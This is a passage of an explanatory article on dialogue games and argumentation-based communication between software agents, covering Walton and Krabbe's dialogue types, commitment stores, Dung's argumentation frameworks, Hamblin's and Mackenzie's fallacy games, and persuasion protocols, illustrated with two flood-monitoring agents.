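# Dialogue Games and Argumentation-Based Communication Between Autonomous Agents

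## What a dialogue game is, and the six types of dialogue

A dialogue game is a set of rules that determine what each participant in a conversation may say next, what each utterance commits its speaker to, when the conversation ends and what its result is. Philosophers have studied such games since Aristotle, and the modern work began around 1970 with Charles Hamblin, who used them to study fallacies. Computer scientists began using dialogue games in the early 1990s, partly to model legal reasoning and partly as communication protocols for software agents.

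An agent here is a program that controls its own execution and pursues goals in some environment. McBurney and Parsons, in *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a network of water monitors, each responsible for flood control in one part of a region. A monitor can collect local data and open a sluice on its own, but some actions only work if several monitors act together. They then have to agree that action is needed, and they may well disagree at first because each has different information.

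### What the general message languages lacked

By the late 1990s, agents had two main languages for communicating. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came from work sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. FIPA ACL, the Agent Communications Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, came from an attempt to create an industry standard. Messages in both languages have two layers. The inner layer holds the content, such as "it is raining today", expressed in a logical language that both agents can process. The outer layer marks the type of utterance, such as an *inform* or a *request*. Both languages were widely applicable because the same utterance types can be used for any topic.

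McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, point out that agents using such general languages have too many choices at each turn, so the number of possible conversations explodes. FIPA ACL has 22 wrappers. If any of them could follow any other, four messages could take 22⁴ = 234,256 forms, even ignoring their content. Restricting the order of messages partly solved this problem without argumentation. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, wrote a grammar of permitted message sequences for KQML, and FIPA published a separate library of interaction protocols.

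The other gap was harder to fill from within the languages because they lacked the necessary utterances. Labrou and Finin (1997), in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, list 36 message types. With these an agent can ask whether a sentence is true (*ask-if*), state it (*tell*), report that it does not hold it (*untell*) or state that it holds the negation (*deny*), but it cannot ask why another agent holds it. The act library that FIPA (2002) adopted as its standard has much the same limitation. Its closest equivalents are acts such as *refuse*, *reject-proposal* and *failure*, which have a slot for a reason. For example, an agent can decline to reserve a ticket and add that the account has insufficient funds. But the reason explains why an action will not happen or did not happen, rather than supporting a disputed statement, and the library has no act for contesting the reason.

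Auctions, the other common way to organise dealings between agents, are even more limited, since a bidder normally cannot give any reason for a bid. If two water monitors using KQML or FIPA ACL disagreed about a coming flood, they could contradict each other but would have no way to settle the disagreement.

### Six types of dialogue

Whether a reply is sensible depends on the kind of conversation. Most researchers in this field start from the classification of dialogues that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe gave in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*. The table below follows their table, as reproduced in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007).

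| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge that the other seems to have | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof, or destroy one | More knowledge, and agreement on it |
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by verbal means |
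| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best for oneself | Make a deal |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional accommodation in the relationship |

These differences affect the rules. Walton and Macagno explain that a commitment in a negotiation is a concession of goods or services, not an assertion that something is true. Participants in an inquiry are generally not allowed to take back what they have established. A deliberation can end without general agreement if someone with authority decides. Persuasion between two parties is zero-sum (one side's win is the other's loss), and Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, suggests that this may be its main difference from information-seeking,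 inquiry and deliberation.

A move that is good in one type of dialogue can be out of place in another. In one of Walton and Krabbe's examples, a wife offers to do the cooking if her husband washes the dishes. He answers "Why should I?", which demands a justification as if she had claimed that he had a duty, when she had only proposed a trade.

Walton and Krabbe write of the goal of a dialogue, as in the last column of the table, but McBurney and Parsons object that only participants can have goals, "since only they are sentient". "Sentient" is an odd word for software, but the objection does not depend on it. An agent may enter a negotiation to reach a deal, but it may also do so to delay one, to find out what the other side knows, or to send a signal to a third party outside the conversation, and it may hide its reasons. McBurney and Parsons therefore speak of participants' goals and dialogue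 outcomes instead of dialogue goals. In practice, the designer of a negotiation protocol cannot assume that everyone who uses it wants an agreement.

Walton and Krabbe did not present their list as complete, and most real conversations, human or artificial, mix several of the types.

### The parts of a game

Definitions of dialogue games differ in detail, but Prakken and McBurney and Parsons broadly agree on the components:

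- The topic language is the logical language for the subject under discussion. "The river will flood tonight" would be a sentence of it.
- The locutions are the types of utterance that the game allows. Each one wraps a sentence, or several, of the topic language.
- Rules for combining locutions settle which locution may or must follow which. Such a rule might bar a participant from asserting *p* and later not-*p* without first retracting *p*.
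- Commitment rules settle how each utterance changes the commitment stores, the public records of what each participant has so far committed to.
- Turn-taking rules settle who may speak next. FIPA ACL has none, and any agent may speak at any time.
- Termination rules settle when the dialogue is over.
- Outcome rules settle its result. In persuasion the result is a winner and a loser, in negotiation an allocation of resources, and in deliberation a decision.

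McBurney and Parsons add rules for how a dialogue begins and for handling conflicting commitments. For instance, if a speaker asserts a sentence and then its negation, the commitment store might keep only the later one, or keep the earlier one until the speaker explicitly withdraws it.

The rules about legal moves form the protocol, which Prakken treats as a mathematical function. Given the dialogue so far, *d*, the protocol returns the set *P*(*d*) of legal next moves. Adding a move *m* from this set to the end of *d* gives a longer legal dialogue, to which the function applies again. When *P*(*d*) is empty, the dialogue has terminated. Strictly, the function also takes a second input, the background knowledge that no participant may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit. The commitment store of participant *a* after dialogue *d* is a set *C*ₐ(*d*), and its next value depends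 only on its present value and the next move.

Prakken leaves strategy, or how a participant chooses among its legal moves, out of the definition of a dialogue game, much as the rules of chess contain no advice on openings. Unlike the games of economic theory, dialogue games assign no payoffs, and some have no winners or losers.

The same few locutions recur across the literature under various names. Prakken's labels for the main ones, with their usual effects, are these:

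| Locution | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claim *p* | Asserts *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | Challenges *p* and asks for reasons | None |
| concede *p* | Admits *p* | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | Withdraws *p* | Removes *p* |
| *p* since *S* | Offers the premises *S* as reasons for *p* | Adds at least the premises *S* |

There is often a sixth, question *p*, which asks whether another participant thinks *p* holds. Some games require the hearer to answer.

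An example with two water-monitoring agents, Upper and Lower, shows how the stores work. The agents disagree about whether the river will flood tonight. The symbol *flood* stands for "the river will flood tonight", and *gauge* stands for "the gauge at the weir reads four metres".

| Move | Speaker | Locution | Upper's store afterwards | Lower's store afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upper | claim *flood* | *flood* | empty |
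| 2 | Lower | why *flood* | *flood* | empty |
| 3 | Upper | *flood* since *gauge* | *flood*, *gauge* | empty |
| 4 | Lower | concede *gauge* | *flood*, *gauge* | *gauge* |

Lower has conceded only the gauge reading, not *flood*, and Upper has not retracted *flood*, so the disagreement is still open. If Upper retracted *flood* now, its store would contain only *gauge*, because retracting a conclusion does not remove its premises.

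Combination rules can constrain such an exchange much more tightly. McBurney and Parsons describe a protocol called Fatio, which adds five locutions to FIPA's 22: assert, question, challenge, justify and retract. Once an agent has asserted something, another may question or challenge it at any later time, and the first agent must then reply at once with a justification. Questioning a statement places no burden on the questioner, but an agent that challenges it must be ready to justify its own refusal to assert the statement, for example with an argument against it. If Lower's demand for reasons at move 2 had been a challenge in Fatio rather than a question, Lower might have had to provide an argument too.

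### Why commitments are not beliefs

In these games, an agent's commitment store is separate from its beliefs. Each participant may have a belief base, a private set of beliefs that can be inconsistent, and Prakken assumes no relation between it and the commitment store. His example is the accused in a criminal trial who publicly defends his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. Hamblin had earlier written that a speaker's store of commitments "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

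FIPA ACL, by contrast, allows an agent to *inform* another of *p* only if it believes *p*, intends the other to believe *p*, and does not already believe that the other has a view on whether *p* is true. McBurney and Parsons note that sincerity is not always desirable, and that the third condition rules out authentication, where one agent must tell another something it already knows, such as a password. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have grounds for insincerity, such as protecting confidential information, but treats such cases as outside the specification's scope.

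A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check whether an agent has the mental state a rule demands. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, argue that a sufficiently clever agent can simulate any such state, so the rules should refer only to verifiable linguistic behaviour. A commitment store meets that requirement because every participant can read it, and a simple program can detect whether a new utterance contradicts an old one.

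In practice, designers have not been strict about this. The same paper names two earlier protocols whose locutions have conditions on private states, and Parsons co-authored one of them. Even Fatio has such a condition: to assert *p*, an agent must want the others to believe that it believes *p*. A liar can satisfy that condition as easily as an honest agent, so Fatio drops FIPA's sincerity requirement but still relies on something unobservable.

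A game based on public commitments also has a drawback. Its result depends on what the participants said and conceded, so an agent can win with a claim it privately believes is false.

Researchers define commitment differently. Hamblin treated it purely as consistency within the conversation. Walton and Krabbe treat it as an obligation to some course of action, with defending a statement as a special case. McBurney and Parsons want it to extend beyond the dialogue, since agents usually talk to achieve something else. In their view, an offer in a commercial negotiation should express willingness to go through with the sale.

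### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

The rules described so far govern who may say what. To decide which of the arguments put forward hold up, most researchers use a separate theory.

An argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Outside mathematics the inference is usually defeasible, which means the premises give a good reason for the conclusion but do not guarantee it. In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken (2017) credits the philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing two ways to defeat such an inference. A rebuttal is an argument for the opposite conclusion, whereas an undercutter is an argument only that the premises do not support the original one. In Pollock's example, the fact that an object looks red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes that reason but gives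 no reason to think the object is some other colour.

Lower could answer Upper in either way. "The river will not flood, since the reservoir upstream has room for the water" is a rebuttal. "A maintenance notice lists that gauge as faulty, so its reading is no evidence of a flood" is an undercutter, and Lower can put it forward even after conceding what the gauge reads. (Some later authors use "undercut" for an attack on a premise. Both usages survive, and a reader has to check which one an author has in mind.)

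When several arguments attack one another, it may not be obvious which to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed how much one can work out while ignoring what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which argument attacks which. The rest follows from a few definitions, where *S* is any set of arguments in the framework.

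- *S* is conflict-free if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
- *S* defends an argument *A* if, for every argument that attacks *A*, some argument in *S* attacks that attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that *A* is acceptable with respect to *S*.)
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
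- The grounded extension is the most cautious choice. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. In a finite framework, start with the empty set and apply *F* again and again until nothing changes. The result is the grounded extension, the least fixed point of *F*.

The first example is a chain of three arguments. *A* is Upper's argument that the river will flood because the gauge reads four metres. *B* is Lower's undercutter about the maintenance notice. *C* is Upper's reply that the notice is a month old and a crew has since replaced the gauge, so the notice is no reason to distrust today's reading. *C* attacks *B*, and *B* attacks *A*.

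The empty set defends only arguments with no attackers, so *F*(∅) = {*C*}. *C* attacks *B*, the only attacker of *A*, so {*C*} defends both *A* and *C*, and *F*({*C*}) = {*A*, *C*}. Applying *F* again adds nothing, because no argument defends *B* against *C*. The grounded extension is therefore {*A*, *C*}. The admissible sets are ∅, {*C*} and {*A*, *C*}. {*A*} is not admissible because it does not defend *A* against *B*, and any set containing *B* either also contains *C*, which attacks *B*, or fails to defend *B* against *C*. {*A*, *C*} contains the other two admissible sets, so it is the only preferred extension, and it is the same as the grounded extension. This is an example of reinstatement, because *B* alone would defeat *A*, but *A* is accepted once *C* defeats *B*.

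The second framework contains *A* and Lower's rebuttal *D*, the argument about room in the reservoir. Their conclusions contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Since both have an attacker, *F*(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {*A*} and {*D*} are both admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. The two arguments conflict, so they cannot be combined, and {*A*} and {*D*} are separate preferred extensions. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, while a bolder one may choose either and defend it consistently. Dung illustrates this case with an old puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not.

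Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension. Each preferred extension contains the grounded one. A new argument that attacks only one of *A* and *D* can break a tie like theirs. A difference in strength can also break it if, as in Pollock's later work and many current systems, a weaker argument's attack on a stronger one fails. If the reservoir data are much more reliable than the gauge, only the attack from *D* on *A* remains, and the grounded extension becomes {*D*}.

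A framework has a fixed set of arguments, whereas in a dialogue the information is spread over the participants and changes as they speak. Prakken describes two ways to apply the theory of frameworks to dialogue. One applies it to whatever the participants have put forward so far, and the other lets each participant use it privately to reason. The choice can change which arguments are accepted. Suppose that Upper never mentions the replacement of the gauge. The public framework then contains only *A* and *B*, its grounded extension is {*B*}, and the flood warning fails, although Upper has the argument that would have defended it.

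## Hamblin's and Mackenzie's games for studying fallacies

The commitment stores and most of the locutions described above come from Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). Logic textbooks traditionally defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, and illustrated each type with a few stock examples. Hamblin called this the Standard Treatment and complained that "nobody, these days, is particularly satisfied with this corner of logic". Logicians had theories of correct inference but no comparable theory of fallacy.

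The textbook definition of a fallacy does not fit begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the logician Richard Whately's example of a person arguing that unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because unlimited liberty to express one's sentiments serves the interest of the community. The premise restates the conclusion, so it cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and the argument is valid. It is still useless to anyone who doubts the conclusion, but explaining why requires mentioning the doubter as well as the argument.

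Hamblin proposed to study such faults through "formal dialectic", in which participants speak in turn under fixed rules and many fallacies become breaches of those rules. He gave the idea a mathematical form in *Mathematical Models of Dialogue* (1971), where the rules define a subset *K* of legal dialogues within the set *D* of all possible dialogues. For example, if the second-last move of a legal dialogue is the question whether *p*, the last move must come from another participant and be "*p*", "not *p*" or "I'm not sure that *p*". Jim Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, later argued in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that fallacies only illustrated Hamblin's larger project of rebuilding logic on the study of dialogue.

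### Hamblin's 1970 system

The main game in the book is the Why-Because System with Questions, which later authors call H. Two players, White and Black, take turns. They can claim, retract, question, ask why, and demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. A player asked "why *S*" may deny *S*, declare no commitment to it, give an equivalent statement, or offer a reason *T* together with "if *T* then *S*".

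Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, restate the rules for the commitment stores, which work roughly as follows:

- Claiming *S* puts *S* in the speaker's store. It also puts *S* in the hearer's store, unless the hearer's next move denies *S* or declares no commitment to it. If the hearer asks why, *S* stays out of the hearer's store until the hearer accepts the reasons, openly or tacitly.
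- Retracting *S* removes it from the speaker's store, unless it is an axiom of the game.
- Asking "why *S*" puts *S* in the hearer's store, unless the hearer replies by denying it or declaring no commitment.
- Asking "*S* or *T*?" puts the statement "*S* or *T*" in both stores, unless the hearer rejects that statement or declares no commitment to it.

A player who does not object to a statement is therefore committed to it. In the earlier flood example, if Lower had changed the subject instead of asking why, *flood* would have gone into its commitment store.

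Hamblin did not require players' commitment stores to be consistent. To meet such a requirement, a player would have to detect very remote consequences of its commitments, which people cannot do. A game that assumed they could would be of little use for studying their mistakes.

The rule about questions deals with the fallacy of many questions, in which a question contains an assumption that the other party has not granted. Suppose Lower asks Upper, "Has the crew repaired the gauge, or is it still broken?" Either answer implies that the gauge broke in the first place. The rules give Upper five replies:

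| Upper's reply | Does "repaired or still broken" enter Upper's store? |
| --- | --- |
| It is repaired | Yes |
| It is still broken | Yes |
| No commitment to "repaired" and none to "still broken" | Yes |
| It is neither | No |
| No commitment to "repaired or still broken" | No |

The third reply amounts to "I don't know which" and still concedes that the gauge broke. Only the last two replies reject the assumption. The question is legal in H, but a questioner who insists on one of the first two replies breaks the rules, because they also allow the others.

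### A circle that the rules let through

H alone does not prevent circular argument. White can ask why *A*, and Black can answer *B* and "if *B* then *A*". White can then ask why *B*, and Black can answer *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Hamblin considered two more rules that together prevent this. The first allows "why *S*" only if the hearer is committed to *S* and the speaker is not. The second requires reasons to be statements that both players are already committed to. Under the second rule, Black can offer *B* only if White is already committed to it, in which case the first rule prevents White from asking why *B*.

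The second rule would prevent Upper from supporting a flood warning with any information that Lower did not already have, although sharing such information is usually the reason for talking. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, notes that Hamblin himself called it "an unnecessarily strong rule".

Woods and Walton showed that the two rules together still leave a gap. In their example, Black starts out committed to *A* and *B*, White only to *B*, and both to "if *A* then *B*" and "if *B* then *A*".

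| Step | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | why *A* | *B*, and if *B* then *A* |
| 2 | claim *A* | claim *C* |
| 3 | retract *B*, why *B* | *A*, and if *A* then *B* |
| 4 | claim *B* | |

Every move is legal, because both players accept Black's reasons when Black gives them. Yet White seems to have accepted *A* because of *B*, and then *B* because of *A*.

It is less clear whether this is a fallacy. White was entitled to retract *B* and then change its mind again, and Woods and Walton concede that one might accuse White of vacillating rather than Black of begging the question. They attribute the difficulty to retraction. In a system they call cumulative, established statements stay established, so one can define a circular argument as one whose conclusion is not established later than its premises. H is not cumulative, so the order in which statements are established does not settle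 whether an argument is circular. They also tried counting *A* as grounded on *B* whenever a player states *A* right after hearing *B* offered as a reason for it. The dialogue is circular on that definition, but they found the definition inadequate because White may have had other reasons for accepting *A* all along.

### Mackenzie's DC, rule by rule

Mackenzie responded with a game called DC in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). DC still allows retraction, but players also keep a record of which statements they have challenged. The table gives the rules as David Moore slightly amended them for tutoring software, as set out in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003).

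| Move | Restriction or required reply | Speaker's store | Hearer's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claim *p* | Illegal if both players are already committed to *p* | Adds *p* | Adds *p* |
| claim *p* in answer to "why *q*" | *p* must not be under challenge by the player who asked | Adds *p* and "if *p* then *q*" | Adds the same |
| question *p* | The reply must be *p*, not *p*, or no commitment | No change | No change |
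| why *p* | The reply must be a retraction of *p*, a reason, or a resolution demand | Removes *p*, adds "why *p*" | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | None | Removes *p* | No change |
| resolve | Legal only against a player whose commitments clash in an obvious way | No change | No change |

Both stores are empty at the start, and each player makes one move per turn.

A player may demand a resolution when the other's commitments are immediately inconsistent, or when the other retracts or challenges an immediate consequence of them. The other player must then give up one of the commitments responsible or, in the second case, affirm the consequence. These demands depend on a deliberately weak logic. In Prakken's example, the statements *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" immediately imply *q* but not *r*, because reaching *r* takes a second step. Mackenzie defined immediate consequence by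 a list of argument patterns that participants recognise as valid at once, to be compiled by observing speakers. According to Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, a pattern belongs on the list if people find it "bizarre" for anyone to doubt the corresponding conditional.

In a circular exchange about the flood, let *p* be "the river will flood tonight" and *q* be "the gauge is working properly". Upper supports *p* with *q*, then tries to support *q* with *p*, on the grounds that a high reading is what one would expect before a flood.

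| Move | Speaker | Locution | Upper's store afterwards | Lower's store afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upper | claim *p* | *p* | *p* |
| 2 | Lower | why *p* | *p* | why *p* |
| 3 | Upper | claim *q* | *p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* | why *p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* |
| 4 | Lower | why *q* | *p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* | why *p*, why *q*, if *q* then *p* |
| 5 | Upper | claim *p* | Illegal | |

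The rule on answering challenges bars move 5. Upper has to answer "why *q*" with something Lower has not challenged, and Lower's store still contains "why *p*" from move 2. The ban on repeating shared commitments does not apply, because Lower dropped *p* from its store when it made that challenge. Upper can still retract *q* or give a new reason for it.

Lower had accepted *q* and "if *q* then *p*" by letting them stand, and together they immediately imply *p*. If Lower had asked "why *p*" again at move 4, Upper could therefore have demanded a resolution, and Lower would have had to affirm *p* or give up one of the two statements.

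DC deals with many questions more simply than H does, because a question adds nothing to either store. If Lower asks whether the gauge broke and the crew has repaired it, Upper can answer "not so", which denies only the combination and commits Upper to neither half. But if the topic language treats "the crew has repaired the gauge" as an unanalysed sentence, the rules can't be applied to the assumption that the gauge broke. Upper can avoid that assumption only by declaring no commitment, and has to wait for another turn to explain. In a trial by Moore and Hobbes, people who used DC complained that they could not give qualified answers.

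### Is a circle always a fault?

The record of challenges would be enough to stop the dialogue that troubled Woods and Walton. White challenged *A* at step 1, so Black could not offer *A* as a reason at step 3. But White had conceded *A* in between, and it seems odd to forbid Black from relying on something White has just agreed to. Woods and Walton objected in 1982 that DC wrongly bans some sequences of this kind.

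Yuan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had two programs debate capital punishment under DC. One program challenged the statement that innocent people get killed, the other gave a reason, and the first did not dispute the reason. When the second program later used the statement to support a different point, the rules treated this as begging the question, although neither program still disputed the statement.

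Mackenzie responded by relaxing the rule to require that a reason be "acceptable" to the challenger. A reason is acceptable if the challenger has not challenged it or if it follows by one step from the challenger's own commitments. The amended rule permits the statement about innocent people, because the first program had accepted both the reason and the conditional linking it to the statement. It still bars move 5 in the flood example, because Lower no longer accepts *q* and so has nothing from which *p* follows.

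The amendment also fits a definition Woods and Walton suggest, under which an argument is circular for a person who would have to know the conclusion to know one of the premises. Suppose a rainfall forecast convinces Lower that the river will flood. Upper can then properly cite the flood as evidence that the gauge works, even though Lower challenged the flood warning earlier. Whether the same two sentences in the same order form a fallacy or a good argument can therefore depend on the hearer.

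The relaxed rule is also too permissive. In another of the debates, a program answered a challenge with "capital punishment is not acceptable", the thesis in dispute. The other program had never formally challenged that thesis, so the rule would allow it as a reason. By 1994 Mackenzie held that neither his theory nor Walton's dealt adequately with begging the question.

### Fallacies that DC permits, and games that never end

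The debates between programs tested the rules more broadly. Each program chose at random from a pool of candidate moves, and an automatic referee rejected any illegal ones. Yuan and colleagues read four transcripts and judged 19 of the 258 legal moves fallacious and 24 of the referee's 35 rulings inappropriate. They relied on their own intuitions, and random players make moves that no sensible debater would, so these figures are poor estimates of how often DC fails in ordinary use. But random play is a good way to find flaws in a set of rules, and some of the flaws it found in DC are serious.

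Several problems came from treating silence as consent. When one program claimed that capital punishment was acceptable, the statement went into both stores. The other program immediately claimed the opposite, but in DC a denial does not remove the original claim. The second program was now committed to both statements, and its opponent could demand that it resolve a contradiction it had never asserted. Yuan and colleagues classify this as a straw man, an attack on a position the other side does not hold. H avoids this problem because an immediate denial keeps the claim out of the hearer's store. In another debate, a program could not answer a question with "yes" or "no" because both answers were already in both stores and the rules forbade repeating them, so its only legal reply was "I am not sure about it".

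Their revised game, DE, distinguishes what a player has asserted from what it has merely left unchallenged, as does Walton and Krabbe's persuasion game PPD. In three new debates they found no case of begging the question, but one way to commit the straw man fallacy remained.

People may do better than random programs. In Moore and Hobbes's trial, participants learned DC, took assigned sides on capital punishment and argued through computer terminals. They broke the rules fairly rarely, and their debates compared well with unconstrained ones for clarity and absence of fallacies, but none of them could accurately say afterwards what the commitment stores contained. A rule that commits people to whatever they don't object to is hard to follow if they cannot remember what they have let pass, and Moore and Hobbes decided that the software should display the stores.

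DC also has no winner and no defined ending. Moore and Hobbes count this as an advantage in teaching, where a debate can be worthwhile without a winner. For debates between programs, Moore's version adds a rule that a player loses once its thesis has left its own store and the opponent's thesis has entered it. Prakken points out that without such a rule the purpose of the game is unspecified, which makes DC adaptable to several types of dialogue but means that its rules cannot keep the players on the subject. The rules allow one player to claim *p*, the other to reply by claiming *q*, the first to ask about *r*, the second to deny *r*, and the first to then retract *s*. Only replies to questions, challenges and resolution demands have to connect with what came before, and even then a reason need not be relevant. In the DE debates, which kept this feature, one program argued that scientific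 techniques will guarantee the success of justice because murderers should receive capital punishment.

### What agent researchers kept

Wells and Reed (2012) observe in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue* that researchers who apply these games to software agents usually look only at DC before devising their own game. The protocols that Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons built from DC are a prominent example. According to Prakken, though, much of the work that claims to build on DC uses only some of its locutions. This work also kept the public commitment store.

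Later systems dropped most of the rules that Mackenzie added to prevent fallacies. Under the usual commitment rules given earlier, a claim commits only the speaker and a challenge commits nobody, so silence no longer counts as consent and no record of challenges remains to block circular arguments. Many later systems also replaced immediate consequence with a logic of defeasible arguments, and added a separate locution, *since*, for giving reasons. In DC, a speaker gives a reason by making a claim in answer to a challenge. Dropping silence as consent was probably sensible for agents with conflicting interests, because an agent with only one move per turn could otherwise have to spend most of its turns objecting to unwelcome claims.

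## Persuasion dialogues and how a winner is decided

A game without a winner, such as DC, leaves two agents who disagree roughly where they started. Later persuasion games have a topic, the statement in dispute, and outcome rules that can determine a winner and a loser. Most of the design problems arise because participants want to avoid losing.

### Two kinds of outcome

Prakken defines the roles in a persuasion dialogue relative to a topic *t*. Participants who hold *t* are its proponents, those who doubt it are its opponents, and any others are neutral third parties. An opponent doesn't have to believe the opposite, so Lower can be an opponent of *flood* without believing that the river will stay within its banks.

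Two functions give the result of a dialogue *d*. One returns the set of winners with respect to *t*, and the other returns the set of losers. They must meet these conditions:

- Nobody both wins and loses.
- There are winners only if there are losers, and the reverse.
- The winners are all proponents or all opponents.
- A winning proponent is still committed to *t* at the end, and a winning opponent is not committed to it.

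So a participant cannot win by adopting the other side's position. But the last condition does not hold in reverse, because a proponent who is still committed to *t* may lose. Prakken uses this possibility to distinguish two kinds of system.

In pure persuasion, only the participants' commitments determine who wins. The proponents win exactly when every proponent and opponent is committed to the topic *t*, and the opponents win exactly when none of them is. With two parties, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes *t* and loses as soon as the proponent retracts *t*. In conflict resolution, the outcome can depend on something other than the participants' commitments, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout the trial.

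In pure persuasion, a party wins only if both parties end up agreeing, at least publicly, so a party can avoid losing by refusing to give in.

The computer scientist Thomas Gordon designed the Pleadings Game in the early 1990s to model the first stage of a civil lawsuit. The game can end in a draw. As Prakken describes it, any claims still in dispute at the end go to the court as open issues, and nobody has won yet. If no issues remain, the plaintiff wins when the main claim follows logically from what the parties have agreed.

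Whatever the outcome rules, the moves themselves follow a common pattern. Prakken lists the typical replies to each locution:

| Locution | Typical replies |
| --- | --- |
| claim *p* | why *p*, claim not-*p*, concede *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *S*, retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* | why *q* or concede *q*, for any premise *q* in *S*; in some systems, a counterargument |
| question *p* | claim *p*, claim not-*p*, retract *p* |
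| concede *p*, retract *p* | None |

(A player who answers a question with "retract *p*" may never have been committed to *p*. The move then just declares that it has no commitment.)

### PPD, a game of pure persuasion

Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue*, brought together Hamblin's permissive style of game and a rigorous style from formal logic, in which players work out what follows from statements already granted. Their permissive game is called "permissive persuasion dialogue" (PPD). Before it starts, the two players, White and Black, each declare some assertions and some concessions. Each then tries to persuade the other to accept its own assertions.

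A speaker who asserts a statement has to defend it on request, while a speaker who concedes one only allows the other side to use it as a premise. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, illustrates the difference with a man and a woman who disagree about whether the fine skating weather will hold. He asks her to agree that the almanac is right, and she does. He can't ask her why she thinks so, because she has conceded the point without undertaking to prove it. Krabbe classes a demand for her reasons as a subtle straw man.

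Players can retract statements, but a player who retracts one premise of an argument also loses the premises that worked together with it and any reasons the player gave for it. Krabbe aims to let people change their minds, which is the point of persuasion, without letting them withdraw premises whenever an argument starts to go against them.

Walton and Krabbe also give each player "dark-side" commitments, which are statements the player is committed to because of its background or past conduct, perhaps without realising it. Suppose the woman in the skating example has always said she trusts the almanac completely, and now asks why its forecast should matter. The man can point to her past statements, and once she admits the commitment, Krabbe would not let her withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue.

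Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains that such a device is needed because a player in Hamblin's game could answer "no commitment" to every question. In Walton's earlier games, a dark-side commitment that a player denies moves immediately to that player's public store, where the opponent can use it as a premise.

Dark-side commitments are awkward for software. Prakken leaves them out of his analysis of PPD because they are hard to model if even their holder may not know them. A referee program could keep a list of them, but the legality of a move would then depend on data that the other player cannot read. McBurney and Parsons made the same objection to rules about private mental states.

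In PPD, each turn must answer everything in the other player's last turn except concessions and retractions. If that turn contained an argument, the player replying must concede or challenge every premise, including the unstated one that links the stated premises to the conclusion. A player whose commitments imply one of the other's assertions must concede that assertion or retract a commitment that implies it. The dialogue stops after a fixed number of turns, and if neither player has given in by then, nobody wins.

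PPD has no counterarguments. Its logic is deductive, so a player who accepts all the premises has to accept the conclusion, and the only way to resist an argument is to challenge a premise.

### What PPD cannot express

Prakken tests persuasion systems on a short conversation about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he answers that it has an airbag. She grants this but argues that the car is not safe, because newspapers recently reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul admits that the newspapers reported this but replies that the reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable sources of technological information. Olga then argues that the car is still not safe, because its top speed is very high.

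PPD can't reproduce this common way of arguing. Olga must assert "the car is not safe" before she can argue for it. After Paul's argument from the airbag, she must also respond to his unstated premise, "if the car has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes it, her commitments imply that the car is safe, so she must accept Paul's claim or retract a commitment. If she challenges it, Paul must argue for it in his next turn, which he never does in the original conversation.

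Paul's answer to the newspaper reports is harder to express in PPD. It is an undercutter, since he argues only that the reports fail to show that the car is unsafe, not that it is safe. The nearest move in PPD is to ask Olga to defend her unstated premise, "if newspapers report this, the car is not safe". But that challenge leaves out Paul's reason for rejecting her inference, so Olga would have to defend it before he had said what was wrong with it.

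Olga's last argument does not fit PPD either. She returns to an earlier choice after seeing how well Paul dealt with her first argument. PPD lets a player give several arguments in one turn, but not add another later.

### Attacks, surrenders and the current winner

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a framework for persuasion dialogues between two parties, a proponent and an opponent of a single topic. Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other party, called its target, which need not be the most recent one. Each reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it.

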